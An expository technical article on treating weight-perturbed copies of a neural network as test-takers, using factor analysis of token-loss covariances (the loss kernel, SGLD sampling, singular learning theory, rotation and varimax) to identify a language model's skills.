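# Treating Perturbed Copies of a Neural Network as Test-Takers to Find Its Skills

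## Tokens as test items and perturbed networks as examinees

Factor analysis is a statistical method psychologists developed to explain why people who do well on one test tend to do well on certain others. It starts from a table of scores, with a row for every person who took the test (the examinee) and a column for every question (the item). When scores on two items rise and fall together across many examinees, a psychologist may suppose that both items draw on the same unobserved ability, or factor. Researchers don't have to name the factors in advance, and can name them afterwards by reading the items that go together and trying to say what they have in common.

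A language model poses a similar problem. It is a neural network, which computes its output using millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts those weights until the network predicts the next piece of a text well. Some arrangements of the weights let it close a bracket or continue a list, but they are not labeled. A single network also gives only one row of scores, which can't show which scores vary together. The solution is to copy the trained network many times, change each copy's weights slightly, and score every copy on the same text. The copies then serve as the examinees, and the pieces of text serve as the questions.

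### Building the score table

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Each test item is one token to predict, together with the context before it, so the same word in two different sentences makes two items. The score is the token loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. Unlike with exam marks, a higher score means a worse answer.

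The examinees take more care. Some directions of change in the weights ruin a network's predictions almost at once, while along others the weights can move a long way with little effect, so equal random noise on every weight could easily produce a class of wrecks. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, drew their perturbed copies from a distribution that favours copies which still perform well and still sit near the original. This is the localized Gibbs posterior:

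p(w) ∝ exp(−β L(w)) · exp(−(γ/2) ‖w − w₀‖²)

Here w is a full set of weights, w₀ is the set that training produced, and L(w) is the total loss on the training data. The first factor shrinks as the training loss grows, and β controls how fast. The second is a bell curve centred on the trained weights, and a larger γ makes it narrower. *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) explains that the form comes from physics, where the probability of finding a system in a given configuration falls exponentially with its energy. Training loss takes the place of energy here. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) applies the same localizing bell curve to transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

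In their main experiment, on an image classifier called Inception-v1, Adam and colleagues chose β so that the average training loss was multiplied by 20, and they set γ to 4,000. With these settings, a copy whose average loss is 0.05 higher than another's at the same distance from the original is less probable by a factor of about 2.7. The bell curve on its own would change a typical weight by only about 0.016.

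Nobody can draw from such a distribution directly when w has millions of entries. The usual substitute is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD, which *Patterning* (2026) describes as gradient descent with added Gaussian noise. One step looks like this:

w(t+1) = w(t) − (ε/2) [β ∇L(w(t)) + γ (w(t) − w₀)] + √ε · noise

The sampler starts at the trained weights. At each step, it uses a small random batch of training data to estimate the direction in which the loss falls fastest, and moves the weights a short way in that direction, as in ordinary training. It also moves them slightly back towards w₀, then adds independent random noise to every weight. The noise keeps the weights moving around the nearest minimum of the loss instead of settling there. For small enough steps ε, the share of time they spend in each region approaches the probability that the formula assigns to it.

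To fill the table, Adam and colleagues ran several such walks, or chains, side by side and discarded the first steps of each as a burn-in period. At every later step they ran the current copy on all the items and stored the losses as a row. With S retained weight samples and N items, the table has S rows and N columns, and the cell in row s and column i holds the loss of copy s on item i. Their Inception table had 7,500 rows, from 15 chains of 500 draws each, and 10,000 columns, one per image. Computing the covariances took three hours on four A100 graphics processors. A second table, for a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, also had 10,000 columns. Its listed settings imply 24,000 rows, but the text gives 30,000, which matches the settings only if burn-in steps are included.

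Those columns were images and sums. For language, Philipp Alexander Kreer and colleagues came closest to the table described here in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025). They computed the covariance, across weight samples, between the loss on each token in a set of training texts and the loss on each token in a set of query texts. They wanted to know which training data had shaped a given prediction, but a factor analyst would start from the same covariances.

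### The common factor model

Charles Spearman laid the foundations of factor analysis in 1904. According to Revelle's *The seductive beauty of latent variable models*, Spearman used unobserved variables mainly to show that the correlations among several cognitive abilities were remarkably consistent, which suggested one common factor behind them all. Spearman named it the general factor, or g. Louis Thurstone later rewrote the method in matrix algebra and extended it from one factor to several.

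In its modern form the model states that

x = μ + Λf + e

where x is the list of one examinee's N scores and μ is the list of average scores. The vector f holds that examinee's values on K factors, with K much smaller than N. These values are the factor scores. Λ is a table with N rows and K columns, and its entries, the loadings, give the weight with which each factor enters each item. What remains is e, a part of the score that is peculiar to the item. The model assumes that the factors are uncorrelated with variance 1, that e is independent of them, and that the e of one item is uncorrelated with the e of any other. The covariance matrix of the scores is then

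Σ = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ

with Ψ a diagonal matrix that holds each item's own leftover variance.

Any covariance between two different items must therefore come from Λ. Suppose a set of closing brackets shares a single factor, and two of them load on it at 0.8 and 0.5. The model predicts a covariance of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 between their losses, and no covariance between either of them and a third token with a loading of zero. This restriction is strong enough that the model can fail to fit the data, which is part of its value. An unrestricted covariance matrix for 10,000 tokens has about 50 million free entries, while a model with ten factors has to produce all of them from 110,000 numbers.

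Machine-learning researchers more often use principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the scores vary most. The two methods look alike and people often confuse them, but they differ in how they treat variance that belongs to one item alone. Principal components summarize total variance, so a single token whose loss varies greatly from copy to copy can end up with its own component. In a factor model, that variance can go into the token's entry in Ψ without affecting the factors. *Factor analysis through the lens of prediction* contrasts the two as fitted models, with one noise variance for all items in probabilistic principal component analysis and a separate one for each item in factor analysis.

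This matters more for narrow skills than for broad ones. A factor that loads at λ on m tokens contributes variance mλ² along its own direction. If m is in the thousands, that total is much larger than the specific variance of any one token, and both methods will find the factor. If only five tokens depend on the factor, a few tokens with large specific variance can obscure it in a principal component analysis. High-variance data points can also dominate raw covariances, so Kreer and colleagues converted covariances to correlations. This gives every token the same variance, but it does not separate shared variance from specific variance.

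### What corresponds to what

| On a human test | On a perturbed network |
|---|---|
| Item: one question | One token to predict, in its context |
| Examinee: one person | One weight sample, a copy of the network with slightly changed weights |
| Population of examinees | The localized Gibbs posterior |
| Score: marks on a question | Token loss, where high means a poor answer |
| Loading: how strongly a question depends on an ability | How strongly a token's loss moves with a factor |
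| Factor score: one person's level of the ability | How far one copy's changes raise or lower the losses that share the factor |
| Specific variance: variation peculiar to one question | Variation in one token's loss that the factors leave unexplained |

On this reading, a "skill" is a shared dependence of many tokens on the same weight changes. If some set of weights matches brackets, copies in which noise damaged those weights should predict closing brackets less well throughout the text than copies in which they stayed intact. The closing brackets would then load on one factor, even if no one had chosen them as a category beforehand.

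This differs from ordinary usage partly because it measures how much performance varies between copies, not how good it is. If every copy predicts a token with near certainty, the token's column hardly varies and the token can't load on any factor, however impressive the prediction. Human tests have the same limitation, since a question that everybody answers correctly gives no information about differences between people. For this reason, a skill that the network holds in several redundant places could be missing from the table.

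The other, more awkward departure is that tokens can depend on the same weights without any skill being involved. Adam and colleagues noticed that losses on images with the same label often rose and fell together because of noise in the unembedding weights, the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into scores for the possible answers. They could recover the labels perfectly by running ten steps of SGLD on an untrained network, which has no skills to find. In a language model the possible answers are tokens, so an analyst should expect factors such as "every place where the right answer is *the*" and would have to remove or at least recognize them. Adam and colleagues also state that their covariances show functional correlation, not causation.

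### Where the analogy strains

Human test-takers differ because of their parents, schooling and habits, whereas the copies share one training history and differ only through random perturbations. Elliott and Murfet note that the localized posterior stays within a single basin of the loss landscape. The population therefore includes no novices. The factors that emerge describe how one network is organized, and they may not be the factors that distinguish separately trained networks.

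The experimenter also chooses the population of perturbed networks, more freely than any psychologist can choose test-takers, and this choice affects the results. When Adam and colleagues set γ low, letting the copies move far from the original network, the images whose losses correlated most tended to share colours. At higher γ, with the same network and the same kind of images, they tended to share a place in a hierarchy of meanings, with dogs grouped with other dogs and near other mammals. Kernels computed at different high values of γ closely resembled one another, which is reassuring, but a report of a network's factors is still incomplete without the settings used to find them.

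Neighbouring rows are near-duplicates because each SGLD step starts from the last, so there are fewer independent examinees than rows. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) handles this in a standard way, with a burn-in period, independent chains and an error estimate from the spread between chains. The update rule allows a rough calculation of the equivalent number of independent rows. A weight that the training loss leaves free keeps a fraction 1 − εγ/2 of its displacement from one step to the next. In the main Inception experiment that fraction is 0.9, and for estimating a covariance that depends on such weights, the 7,500 rows are equivalent to roughly 800 independent ones. For the arithmetic transformer the fraction is 0.997 and the equivalent number is below 100. These figures are pessimistic, because weights that the loss constrains tightly lose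 their displacement faster.

The Inception table has 7,500 rows for 10,000 items, or 0.75 rows per item, even before any allowance for how much the rows resemble one another. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), which analysed the answers of 25 language models to 240 questionnaire items, cites rules of thumb for human samples of at least 100 subjects, or about five per item. With only 7,500 rows, the sample covariance matrix for the items has rank at most 7,499, so at least 2,501 independent combinations of items show no variation in the sample, even if they would vary in a larger one.

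Adding rows takes only computing time, which makes the problem more manageable. Timaeus, a research organization that has done much of the work on these samplers, reported in its review of 2024 that a few hundred draws over a handful of chains often gave consistent measurements even for large models. But that finding concerned a single number per model, whereas a table with 10,000 columns requires estimating about 50 million covariances. Adam and colleagues found that the quality of their correlations depended significantly on the total number of draws. The questionnaire study is a more useful precedent. Its analysts ran each model repeatedly, weighted the runs so that repeats did not count as new examinees, and checked that the factors from one half of the runs reappeared in the other half. The equivalent check for perturbed copies would be to fit the factors on half of the chains and compare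 the loadings with those from the other half.

The last strain on the analogy concerns Ψ, and it affects how to interpret the numbers. Spearman's scheme divided each score into a common part, a specific part and an error, and Revelle points out that the last two cannot be separated when people take the test only once. Retesting helps to separate them. Revelle cites nine questionnaire items on impulsivity that had an average correlation of only 0.11 with each other but 0.52 with themselves several weeks later, so much of what had looked like noise was stable and specific to the item.

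If a fixed copy of the network is run on the same token twice, with any deliberate randomness switched off, the loss is the same apart from hardware rounding. The retest correlation is therefore 1, and with no measurement error, Spearman's correction for unreliable tests is unnecessary. The covariances still have sampling error because they are estimated from a limited number of copies, but a large specific variance means that the token's loss depends on the weight changes in some way that the factors miss. The effect may be curved, which a linear model cannot capture. Or the token may be the only one in the table that depends on a particular skill, in which case adding more tokens of the same kind would turn its specific variance into a factor.

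### Work that joins the two fields

The most direct attempt to combine psychometrics with this sort of weight sampling is the Latent Space of Capabilities project, which Timaeus ran with the Gradient Institute, an independent research nonprofit in Sydney. The partners called their approach "singular psychometrics", after singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's mathematical theory of models in which many different weight settings produce the same behaviour. Timaeus, which also partnered with the UK AI Security Institute on the project, asked whether a model that scores well on an evaluation has memorized the answers or learned something general.

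The project's public code, the Gradient Institute's *Analysis Tools for Singular Psychometrics* (2025), contains prototype tools for principal component analysis, for a variant that permits only non-negative parts, and for a decomposition of tables with more than two dimensions. It uses cross-validation to choose between candidate models. Some of the data are token losses, as in the table above, but the rows come from successive training steps of Pythia, a family of openly available language models. One demonstration looks for "latent developmental factors" in the smallest of the models it covers, Pythia-70m. This is closer to testing one child every month than to testing a class. Tokens will group together in such a table if the network learned them at the same time, even if they rely on separate weights. Perturbed copies of the finished network could in principle separate them.

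The project's code also analyses the local learning coefficient, a measure of a model's complexity. Researchers estimate it from how much the training loss rises, on average, across weight samples, which are perturbed copies of the model. Averaging over these copies discards the differences between them that factor analysis needs.

The repository lists a 2025 article, *Psychometrics for Pythia*, by Liam Carroll, Alistair Reid, Jesse Hoogland and four others. In August 2026, Hoogland wrote in the closing update to Timaeus' funding proposal *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp* that the team had not published the singular psychometrics work. He said finishing it had become less valuable because other researchers had independently taken up some of its key ideas, including item response theory, the branch of psychometrics that models the chance of a correct answer from the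 examinee's ability and the question's properties. Some of the remaining ideas went into a paper on the compressibility of networks.

The parts of this method appear in separate works. Kreer and colleagues use the token-by-token covariances for attribution. Adam and colleagues explore the table of perturbed copies with nearest neighbours and two-dimensional maps, and mention token losses in language models as a possible extension. The Gradient Institute and Timaeus apply the factor models to training checkpoints. None of these works reports fitting a common factor model to the token losses of perturbed copies and reading its factors as skills, so that combination is an inference from them.

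## What the covariance of two token losses measures

What a factor in the score table can mean depends on what it means for the losses on two tokens to vary together across perturbed copies. Adam and colleagues call the matrix of covariances between losses the loss kernel:

K(z, z′) = Cov[ℓ_z(w), ℓ_z′(w)]

Here z and z′ are two tokens in their contexts, ℓ_z(w) is the loss of copy w on token z, and the covariance runs over copies drawn from the localized Gibbs posterior. A positive entry means that copies which predict z badly tend to predict z′ badly too. A negative entry means that weight changes which hurt one prediction tend to help the other. The diagonal entry K(z, z) is the variance of a single token's loss. Dividing by the standard deviations gives the correlation form:

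R(z, z′) = K(z, z′) / √(K(z, z) K(z′, z′))

R lies between −1 and 1. Doubling every loss or adding a constant to each one does not change R. Adam and colleagues set R to zero for a token whose loss never varies.

Bayesian statisticians studied this matrix before anyone computed it for a neural network. Iba (2023), in *W-Kernel and Its Principal Space for Frequentist Evaluation of Bayesian Estimators*, calls it W and builds it from log-probabilities instead of losses, which gives the same matrix because the two minus signs cancel. Earlier statisticians had used a more general version to measure how much an analysis's conclusions depended on particular observations, and that use is a good guide to what the covariance measures.

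### A covariance is a response to training data

Suppose that token z counts slightly more in training. Adding ρ times its loss to the total training loss changes the population of perturbed networks to

p_ρ(w) ∝ exp(−β [L(w) + ρ ℓ_z(w)]) · exp(−(γ/2) ‖w − w₀‖²)

With ρ = 0 this is the original population, and ρ = 1 corresponds to one more appearance of z in the training data. The average loss on another token z′ is a ratio of two integrals. The numerator weights ℓ_z′(w) by the expression above, and the denominator is the normalizing constant. Differentiating the numerator with respect to ρ brings down a factor of −βℓ_z and contributes −β E[ℓ_z ℓ_z′]. Differentiating the denominator contributes +β E[ℓ_z] E[ℓ_z′]. Together they make a covariance:

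d/dρ E[ℓ_z′] = −β K(z, z′), at ρ = 0

If the losses on two tokens z and z′ have a positive covariance, training more on z lowers the expected loss on z′. With β = 0.001 and a covariance of 0.5, one extra appearance of z lowers the expected loss on z′ by about 0.0005. A hundred extra appearances lower it by about 0.05, if the response stays linear.

Physicists know this identity as the fluctuation–dissipation theorem. How a system fluctuates when left alone determines how it responds to a small push. Elliott and Murfet trace a parallel history in statistics, where Gustafson published a version in 1996. They point out that the identity for weights on individual training examples is exact. It holds for any posterior at any temperature (1/β), whether or not the model describes the data well, and a single set of samples is enough to estimate it. It also gives "sharing a skill" a concrete meaning,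 which is that two tokens share a skill to the extent that more practice on the first would improve predictions of the second.

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* uses this derivative to measure influence. Apart from the factor β, the Bayesian influence of a training token on a query token is minus the covariance of their losses, so a negative influence means the training token helps the model predict the query token. The loss kernel reverses the sign and treats training and query tokens alike.

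*Structural Inference* (2025) defines the susceptibility of any quantity that depends on the weights as its response to a small change in the data distribution, and proves that this too can be computed from the unperturbed posterior. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) estimates it as the sample covariance over SGLD draws. The proportions in a data distribution must add up to one, so increasing z's share reduces the share of everything else. Susceptibilities therefore use ℓ_z minus the average loss, whereas the loss kernel uses ℓ_z alone. Centring the scores this way changes the question slightly, to whether z′ gains when z displaces an average token.

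All of this describes an average over perturbed copies, and a network retrained on altered data might respond differently. Kreer and colleagues tested this by retraining small image classifiers on random subsets of the training data. The covariances predicted the resulting losses about as well as the best classical approximation. They did worse on a small language model, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of sampling.

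The identity also gives a reason to look for a short list of factors. Suppose we keep only the leading principal directions of the kernel and replace each token's loss with its projection onto them. Iba shows that the loss's covariance with any other quantity A then changes by at most √(Var(A) × the sum of the discarded eigenvalues), where each eigenvalue is the variance along one principal direction. So if a few eigenvalues account for nearly all the variance, a few directions are enough to predict how any quantity in the network responds to reweighting any token in the table.

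### Gradients as loadings

To see why two particular tokens covary, it helps to approximate the losses near the trained weights. Let n be the number of training tokens, L̄ = L/n the average loss, and t = nβ, so that βL = tL̄. Assume for now that w₀ is a regular minimum, meaning that the average loss curves upwards in every direction away from it, and leave out the localizing bell curve. Writing Δ for w − w₀, the average loss close to w₀ is

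L̄(w) ≈ L̄(w₀) + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss and describes its curvature. Putting this into the Gibbs posterior gives a Gaussian distribution for Δ, with covariance matrix (1/t)H⁻¹. A single token's loss is usually not at its own minimum at w₀, so to a first approximation it changes linearly: ℓ_z(w) ≈ ℓ_z(w₀) + gᵀΔ, where g is the gradient of that token's loss. The covariance of two linear functions of a Gaussian vector is then

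Cov[ℓ_z, ℓ_z′] ≈ (1/t) gᵀH⁻¹g′

Elliott and Murfet show that the error is of order 1/t². This error includes second-order effects that can make all losses rise together. Apart from its sign and the factor 1/t, the right-hand side is the classical influence function. Statisticians derive that function by calculating how far the minimum moves when one observation gains weight. Computing it directly requires inverting H, which has a trillion entries for a network with a million weights, but sampling the covariance avoids the inversion.

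Now choose axes along which H is diagonal, with curvatures λ₁, λ₂ and so on. The formula becomes a sum over directions k:

Cov[ℓ_z, ℓ_z′] ≈ Σ_k [g_k / √(tλ_k)] · [g′_k / √(tλ_k)]

The common factor model also writes covariance as a sum of products of loadings. Here, the loading of token z on direction k is its slope in that direction divided by √(tλ_k). A copy's factor score is √(tλ_k)Δ_k, its displacement along k in standard deviations. These scores are uncorrelated and have variance 1, as the factor model requires. This reading of the formula is an inference, and it produces as many factors as there are weights. Factor analysis is useful only if a few combinations account for most of what the tokens share. If only one token in the table has a slope in a given direction, that direction adds to the token's specific variance.

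Flat directions contribute most to the covariance because each direction's contribution is divided by its curvature. The copies spread furthest where the average loss rises slowest, so if a token's prediction changes along such a direction, its loss varies a lot from copy to copy. The copies barely move in steep directions, so even a large slope in a token's loss produces little covariance there.

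However, if the network's predicted probabilities were exactly right, H would equal the average of ggᵀ over the data, by a standard result in statistics. The mean squared slope in direction k would then be λ_k, so tokens would have small slopes in the directions where the loss is flat. After division by the curvature, every direction would have the same mean squared loading. Iba derives the corresponding relation between the eigenvalues of W, the gradients and the curvature for simple models with weak priors. This relation implies that a principal component analysis of such a network's complete training data would find no leading components. Any structure would have to come from the network's errors, the selection of tokens for the table, the bell curve, or features of the loss that a quadratic approximation misses.

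### The same two tokens in different populations

Suppose a network has only two weights, and the average loss has a curvature of 100 along the first and 1 along the second. The loss on token A has the gradient (1, 0.2), and the loss on token B has the gradient (1, −0.2). Increasing the first weight raises both losses, while increasing the second raises A's loss and lowers B's.

Suppose first that the experimenter adds independent random noise of equal variance to both weights. The covariance is proportional to 1 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96, and each variance to 1 + 0.04 = 1.04, so the correlation is about +0.92 and A and B look like two questions on the same subject.

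Under the Gibbs posterior, we divide each product by the curvature of its weight. The covariance is proportional to 1/100 − 0.04/1 = −0.03 and each variance to 1/100 + 0.04/1 = 0.05, so the correlation is −0.6. It is negative because the steep first weight, on which the tokens agree, hardly varies, and four-fifths of each loss's variance comes from the flat second weight, on which they disagree.

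Localization lies between these cases. The bell curve adds the same amount of curvature in every direction, and Kreer and colleagues show that to leading order this replaces H by H + (γ/t)I, where I is the identity matrix. Statisticians already use this remedy, called damping, when H is hard to invert. In the example it has the following effect:

| Localization, γ/t | Correlation between A and B |
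|---|---|
| 0 (Gibbs posterior alone) | −0.60 |
| 1 | −0.34 |
| 3.125 | 0 |
| 10 | +0.43 |
| 100 | +0.85 |
| No limit (equal noise) | +0.92 |

The trained network is the same in every row, so whether A and B seem to share a skill or compete for one depends on the choice of examinees. The experimenter can also choose which weights vary. In their language-model experiments, Kreer and colleagues perturbed only some weights, mainly those of the attention layers, which carry information between positions in a text. This is equivalent to deleting the entries for the other weights from the gradients and from H. In the example, holding the second weight fixed would give A and B a correlation of exactly 1.

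The ratio γ/t was 200 in the main Inception experiment (t = 20, γ = 4,000) and 60 for the arithmetic transformer. The training loss restrains the copies more than the bell curve does only in directions whose curvature exceeds this ratio. At a ratio of 200, the two tokens in the example would correlate at +0.89, close to the result for equal noise.

This suggests a less reassuring explanation for the similarity between kernels at high γ. Adam and colleagues found that the Inception kernel stabilized between γ = 900 and γ = 1,500, or ratios of 45 to 75. If few directions in the network are steeper than that, the correlations may have stopped changing because curvature no longer contributed to them. They would then be close to the cosines of the angles between the tokens' gradients, and their stability would be little evidence about the loss landscape. Comparing the kernel with those cosines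 would test this explanation. There is some evidence that curvature or higher-order effects matter in image classifiers, where Kreer and colleagues' covariances made better predictions in retraining tests than plain inner products of gradients did.

### Mechanisms that use separate weights

Adam and colleagues also prove a result that holds at every β and γ. Suppose the weights fall into two groups, w_A and w_B, and the loss on each training example depends on only one group. The total loss is then a sum, L_A(w_A) + L_B(w_B), so its exponential is a product. The bell curve is also a product, because ‖w − w₀‖² is a sum over individual weights. The posterior therefore splits into one distribution for w_A and another for w_B, which makes the two groups statistically independent. If one token's loss depends only on w_A and another's depends only on w_B, their covariance must be zero. Adam and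 colleagues tested this prediction on the arithmetic transformer.

The condition on every training example matters because two token losses can correlate even when they have no weight in common. Suppose two tokens depend on one weight each, with gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), but other training examples depend on both weights together, so that H has 1 on its diagonal and 0.5 off it. Inverting H gives 1.33 on the diagonal and −0.67 off it, so without localization the two losses correlate at −0.5. The correlation is negative because an increase in one weight raises the training loss least when the other weight decreases to compensate, so the two weights tend to move in opposite directions across the copies.

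Adam and colleagues doubt that the mechanisms in real networks occupy disjoint weights, because a single part of a network is often involved in several unrelated computations. They suggest that mechanisms might separate only after a change of coordinates. The proof would still hold if the axes were rotated, since the bell curve is equally wide in every direction, but it generally would not survive stretching or bending them, because the bell curve might no longer split into a product.

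Two token losses can have zero covariance even when they depend on the same weights. For example, tokens A and B each depend on both weights, but their covariance is zero at γ/t = 3.125. A block of zeros in the kernel is better evidence of separate mechanisms if it remains after the experimenter changes β and γ.

### When the curvature is zero

Neural networks generally don't have regular minima. Many different weight settings produce the same predictions, so H has zero eigenvalues and H⁻¹ does not exist. The formula with H⁻¹ cannot be used, but the covariance and the fluctuation–dissipation identity don't need H⁻¹. Elliott and Murfet regard this as a main reason to work with covariances.

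Near such a minimum, the weights can be split into two sets of coordinates. In the first, the loss is quadratic, as before. In the second, it starts with terms of third order or higher and may be completely flat along some curves. If the network can represent the true distribution of the data exactly, and every minimum gives the same predictions, each token's loss is constant along these curves, so they don't contribute to the covariance. Otherwise, the losses of individual tokens can have slopes along a flat curve that cancel in the average. Their leading-order covariance in that direction is g_k g′_k/γ, which depends on the bell curve and not on the training loss.

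Temperature can also affect the correlation when the average loss has zero curvature in some direction. At a regular minimum without localization, t cancels from the leading-order correlation. Suppose instead that the average loss is ½u² + v⁴, which has zero curvature in v at the minimum. Across copies, the variance of u is 1/t, while the variance of v is about 0.34/√t, which shrinks much more slowly as t grows. The correlation between two tokens with slopes (1, 1) and (1, −1) then changes sign even without a localizing bell curve, from about +0.49 when t = 1 to −0.20 when t = 20 and −0.94 when t = 10,000.

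*Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (2026) reports experiments on small models with this kind of minimum, including mixture models and reduced-rank regression. As the temperature changed, susceptibilities peaked near points where the structure of the posterior changed. Elliott and Murfet give a physical example, a simulated 20 × 20 grid of magnetic spins that each tend to align with their neighbours. A wall with a single gap divides the grid into halves, and they measure how strongly one spin in the left half covaries with each half. At moderate temperatures, the covariance with its own half is more than 25 times the covariance with the other, so the wall is easy to detect. With the wall unchanged, the ratio drops towards 1 near the temperature at which the whole grid starts to align.

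### Whether the asymptotic theory applies in practice

Singular learning theory describes these minima in the limit of large t. At a regular minimum of a model with d weights, the average excess loss across copies approaches d/(2t). At a singular minimum, the learning coefficient, which is smaller, replaces d/2. Elliott and Murfet also cite a companion result that susceptibilities estimated from a finite training set converge to their values for the whole data distribution as nβ goes to infinity and β goes to zero. Researchers disagree about whether real experiments are anywhere near these limits.

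The forum post *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* accepts the theorems and praises the experiments but argues that the theorems do not explain the experimental results. The theory holds the number of weights fixed while the amount of data grows, and in the worst case the data needed for its predictions to hold could grow exponentially with some power of the number of weights. Exact singularities are also fragile, because a tiny mismatch between network and data can give a flat direction a little curvature. In the limit of infinite data, the network then behaves like a regular model, even if it looks singular at ordinary sample sizes.

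The post's first case is networks learning modular addition with a squared-error loss. A different theory, which treats each neuron's weights as random draws from a shared distribution, makes predictions for these networks that experiments confirm, and its leading term does not come from the neighbourhood of any singularity. The second case is a two-layer linear network that learns to reproduce a matrix. Singular learning theory needs a clear gap between the matrix's important components and components that are exactly zero, but in trained networks the components of weight matrices tend to shrink gradually, following a power law. The author finds that the singular prediction is then wrong even about the rate of change with the amount of data. This is suggestive, but the post leaves out much of the calculation, and its author concedes that worst-case bounds are a weak argument on their own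 because complex systems often behave better than the worst case.

The published settings support the critic on the narrower question of whether the limiting formulas apply. For a regular model with a million weights at t = 20, the limiting formula gives an average excess loss of 25,000 per image, while guessing blindly among ImageNet's 1,000 classes gives a loss of only 6.9. The quadratic approximation would fail long before the copies reached such losses, so the limit can't describe that population. For a singular model to stay below an excess loss of 1 at the same t, its learning coefficient would have to be below 20. In the Inception experiment, the copies probably stay close to the trained network in large part because of the bell curve, which neither limiting formula includes.

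This criticism doesn't affect the fluctuation–dissipation identity, which holds without taking any limit. A factor found in the token losses can still describe which predictions would improve together, in the population the experimenter sampled, if the training data changed slightly. More evidence is needed to attribute the factor to a singularity in the loss landscape, or to any other property of the network that doesn't depend on β and γ. The post's author would prefer to call such measurements thermodynamic. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a rigorous method for choosing β and γ, and they propose deliberately varying both to examine the loss landscape at different scales. For factor analysis, that would mean fitting the factors at several settings and checking which reappear.

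## Rotation and indeterminacy in factor analysis

Even if an experimenter has settled on β and γ and knows every covariance between token losses exactly, the covariances do not determine the factors uniquely. Many tables of loadings reproduce the same covariances, which is the problem of rotation. Once an analyst has chosen one table, many sets of factor scores still fit it equally well, which is the problem of indeterminacy. The two problems have different causes and need different remedies, but writers often treat them as one, as Johnson (2014) notes in *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis*.

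### Turning the axes

A rotation multiplies the table of loadings Λ by an orthogonal matrix R, which is a square matrix with RRᵀ = I. Such a matrix turns or reflects the axes and leaves lengths and angles alone. The part of the covariance that comes from the factors becomes

(ΛR)(ΛR)ᵀ = ΛRRᵀΛᵀ = ΛΛᵀ

so it does not change. If the factor scores change from f to Rᵀf at the same time, every copy's losses also stay the same, because (ΛR)(Rᵀf) = Λf. The new scores have covariance matrix RᵀR = I, so they are still uncorrelated with variance 1. The rotated factors satisfy every assumption of the model, with the same Ψ.

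A small example makes the consequences easier to see. Take three closing brackets and three numerals in a numbered list, and rescale each token's loss to variance 1. The brackets load at 0.8 on one factor and the numerals at 0.8 on another. Turning the axes by 45 degrees divides each 0.8 between two columns, as 0.8/√2 ≈ 0.57:

| Tokens | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 1 after turning | Factor 2 after turning |
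|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three brackets | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Three numerals | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | −0.57 |

The rotation leaves the correlations unchanged. Two brackets correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 before it and at 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.64 after it, while a bracket and a numeral correlate at 0 before it and at 0.32 − 0.32 = 0 after it. But the first table suggests a network with separate mechanisms for brackets and numerals, while the second suggests one in which all six tokens share a general factor and a second, contrasting factor helps one kind of token at the expense of the other.

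*Factor analysis through the lens of prediction* points out that rotating the factors doesn't change the fitted probability distribution, so it doesn't change any forecast of some scores from others. An analyst can therefore use held-out copies to choose the number of factors, but not their orientation.

Principal component analysis orders directions by variance, which fixes them only when the variances differ. In the example, the two largest eigenvalues tie at 1 + 2 × 0.64 = 2.28, so any pair of perpendicular directions in the plane is equally good, and sampling error determines which pair the analyst sees.

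If each bracket instead correlates with each numeral at 0.1, so that either loss accounts for 1% of the variance of the other, the two largest eigenvalues are no longer tied. The largest is 2.28 + 3 × 0.1 = 2.58, and its component is general, weighting all six tokens equally. The contrast comes second, at 2.28 − 0.3 = 1.98, and the other four eigenvalues are 0.36 each. The general component accounts for 43% of the total variance of 6, although the brackets and numerals are almost uncorrelated. A correlation of −0.1 would have put the contrast first. A general first component is therefore very weak evidence of a general skill.

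### Simple structure

To choose among rotations, Thurstone preferred the one with the most zeros in the table of loadings, because he reasoned that a typical test item should need only a few of the available abilities. He called this pattern simple structure. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) reprints the five criteria from Thurstone's 1947 book. For example, each item should have at least one zero loading, and for any two factors only a few items should load on both.

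Thurstone checked these criteria by eye, on plots of one factor's loadings against another's. In a convincing plot, most points lie near the origin or along two streaks that radiate from it, and the analyst can lay the axes along the streaks. If the points fill a disc evenly, the analyst has no reason to prefer one position for the axes over another. Thurstone recalled that this simple idea met with "a storm of protest from the statisticians". In 1956, Anderson and Rubin gave the protest a formal basis by showing that all rotations fit equally well when the factors are Gaussian.

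Henry Kaiser's varimax criterion of 1958 replaced Thurstone's eye with a formula. It chooses the R that maximizes

V = Σₖ [ (1/N) Σᵢ λᵢₖ⁴ − ((1/N) Σᵢ λᵢₖ²)² ]

where λᵢₖ is the loading of token i on factor k after rotation. The expression in square brackets is the variance of the squared loadings in one column. It is large when a column has some big loadings and many near zero, and it is zero when all the loadings in a column are the same size. For the six tokens, turning the axes by an angle θ away from the two groups gives V = 0.2048 cos²(2θ). This is highest at θ = 0, with one factor for brackets and one for numerals, and falls to zero at 45 degrees, where the general factor appears.

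Varimax would return the same two groups even if the general factor were real. In a network where one set of weights affects all six tokens and another trades brackets off against numerals, the losses would have the same correlations as before. Varimax favors sparse loadings whether or not the network's mechanisms are sparse.

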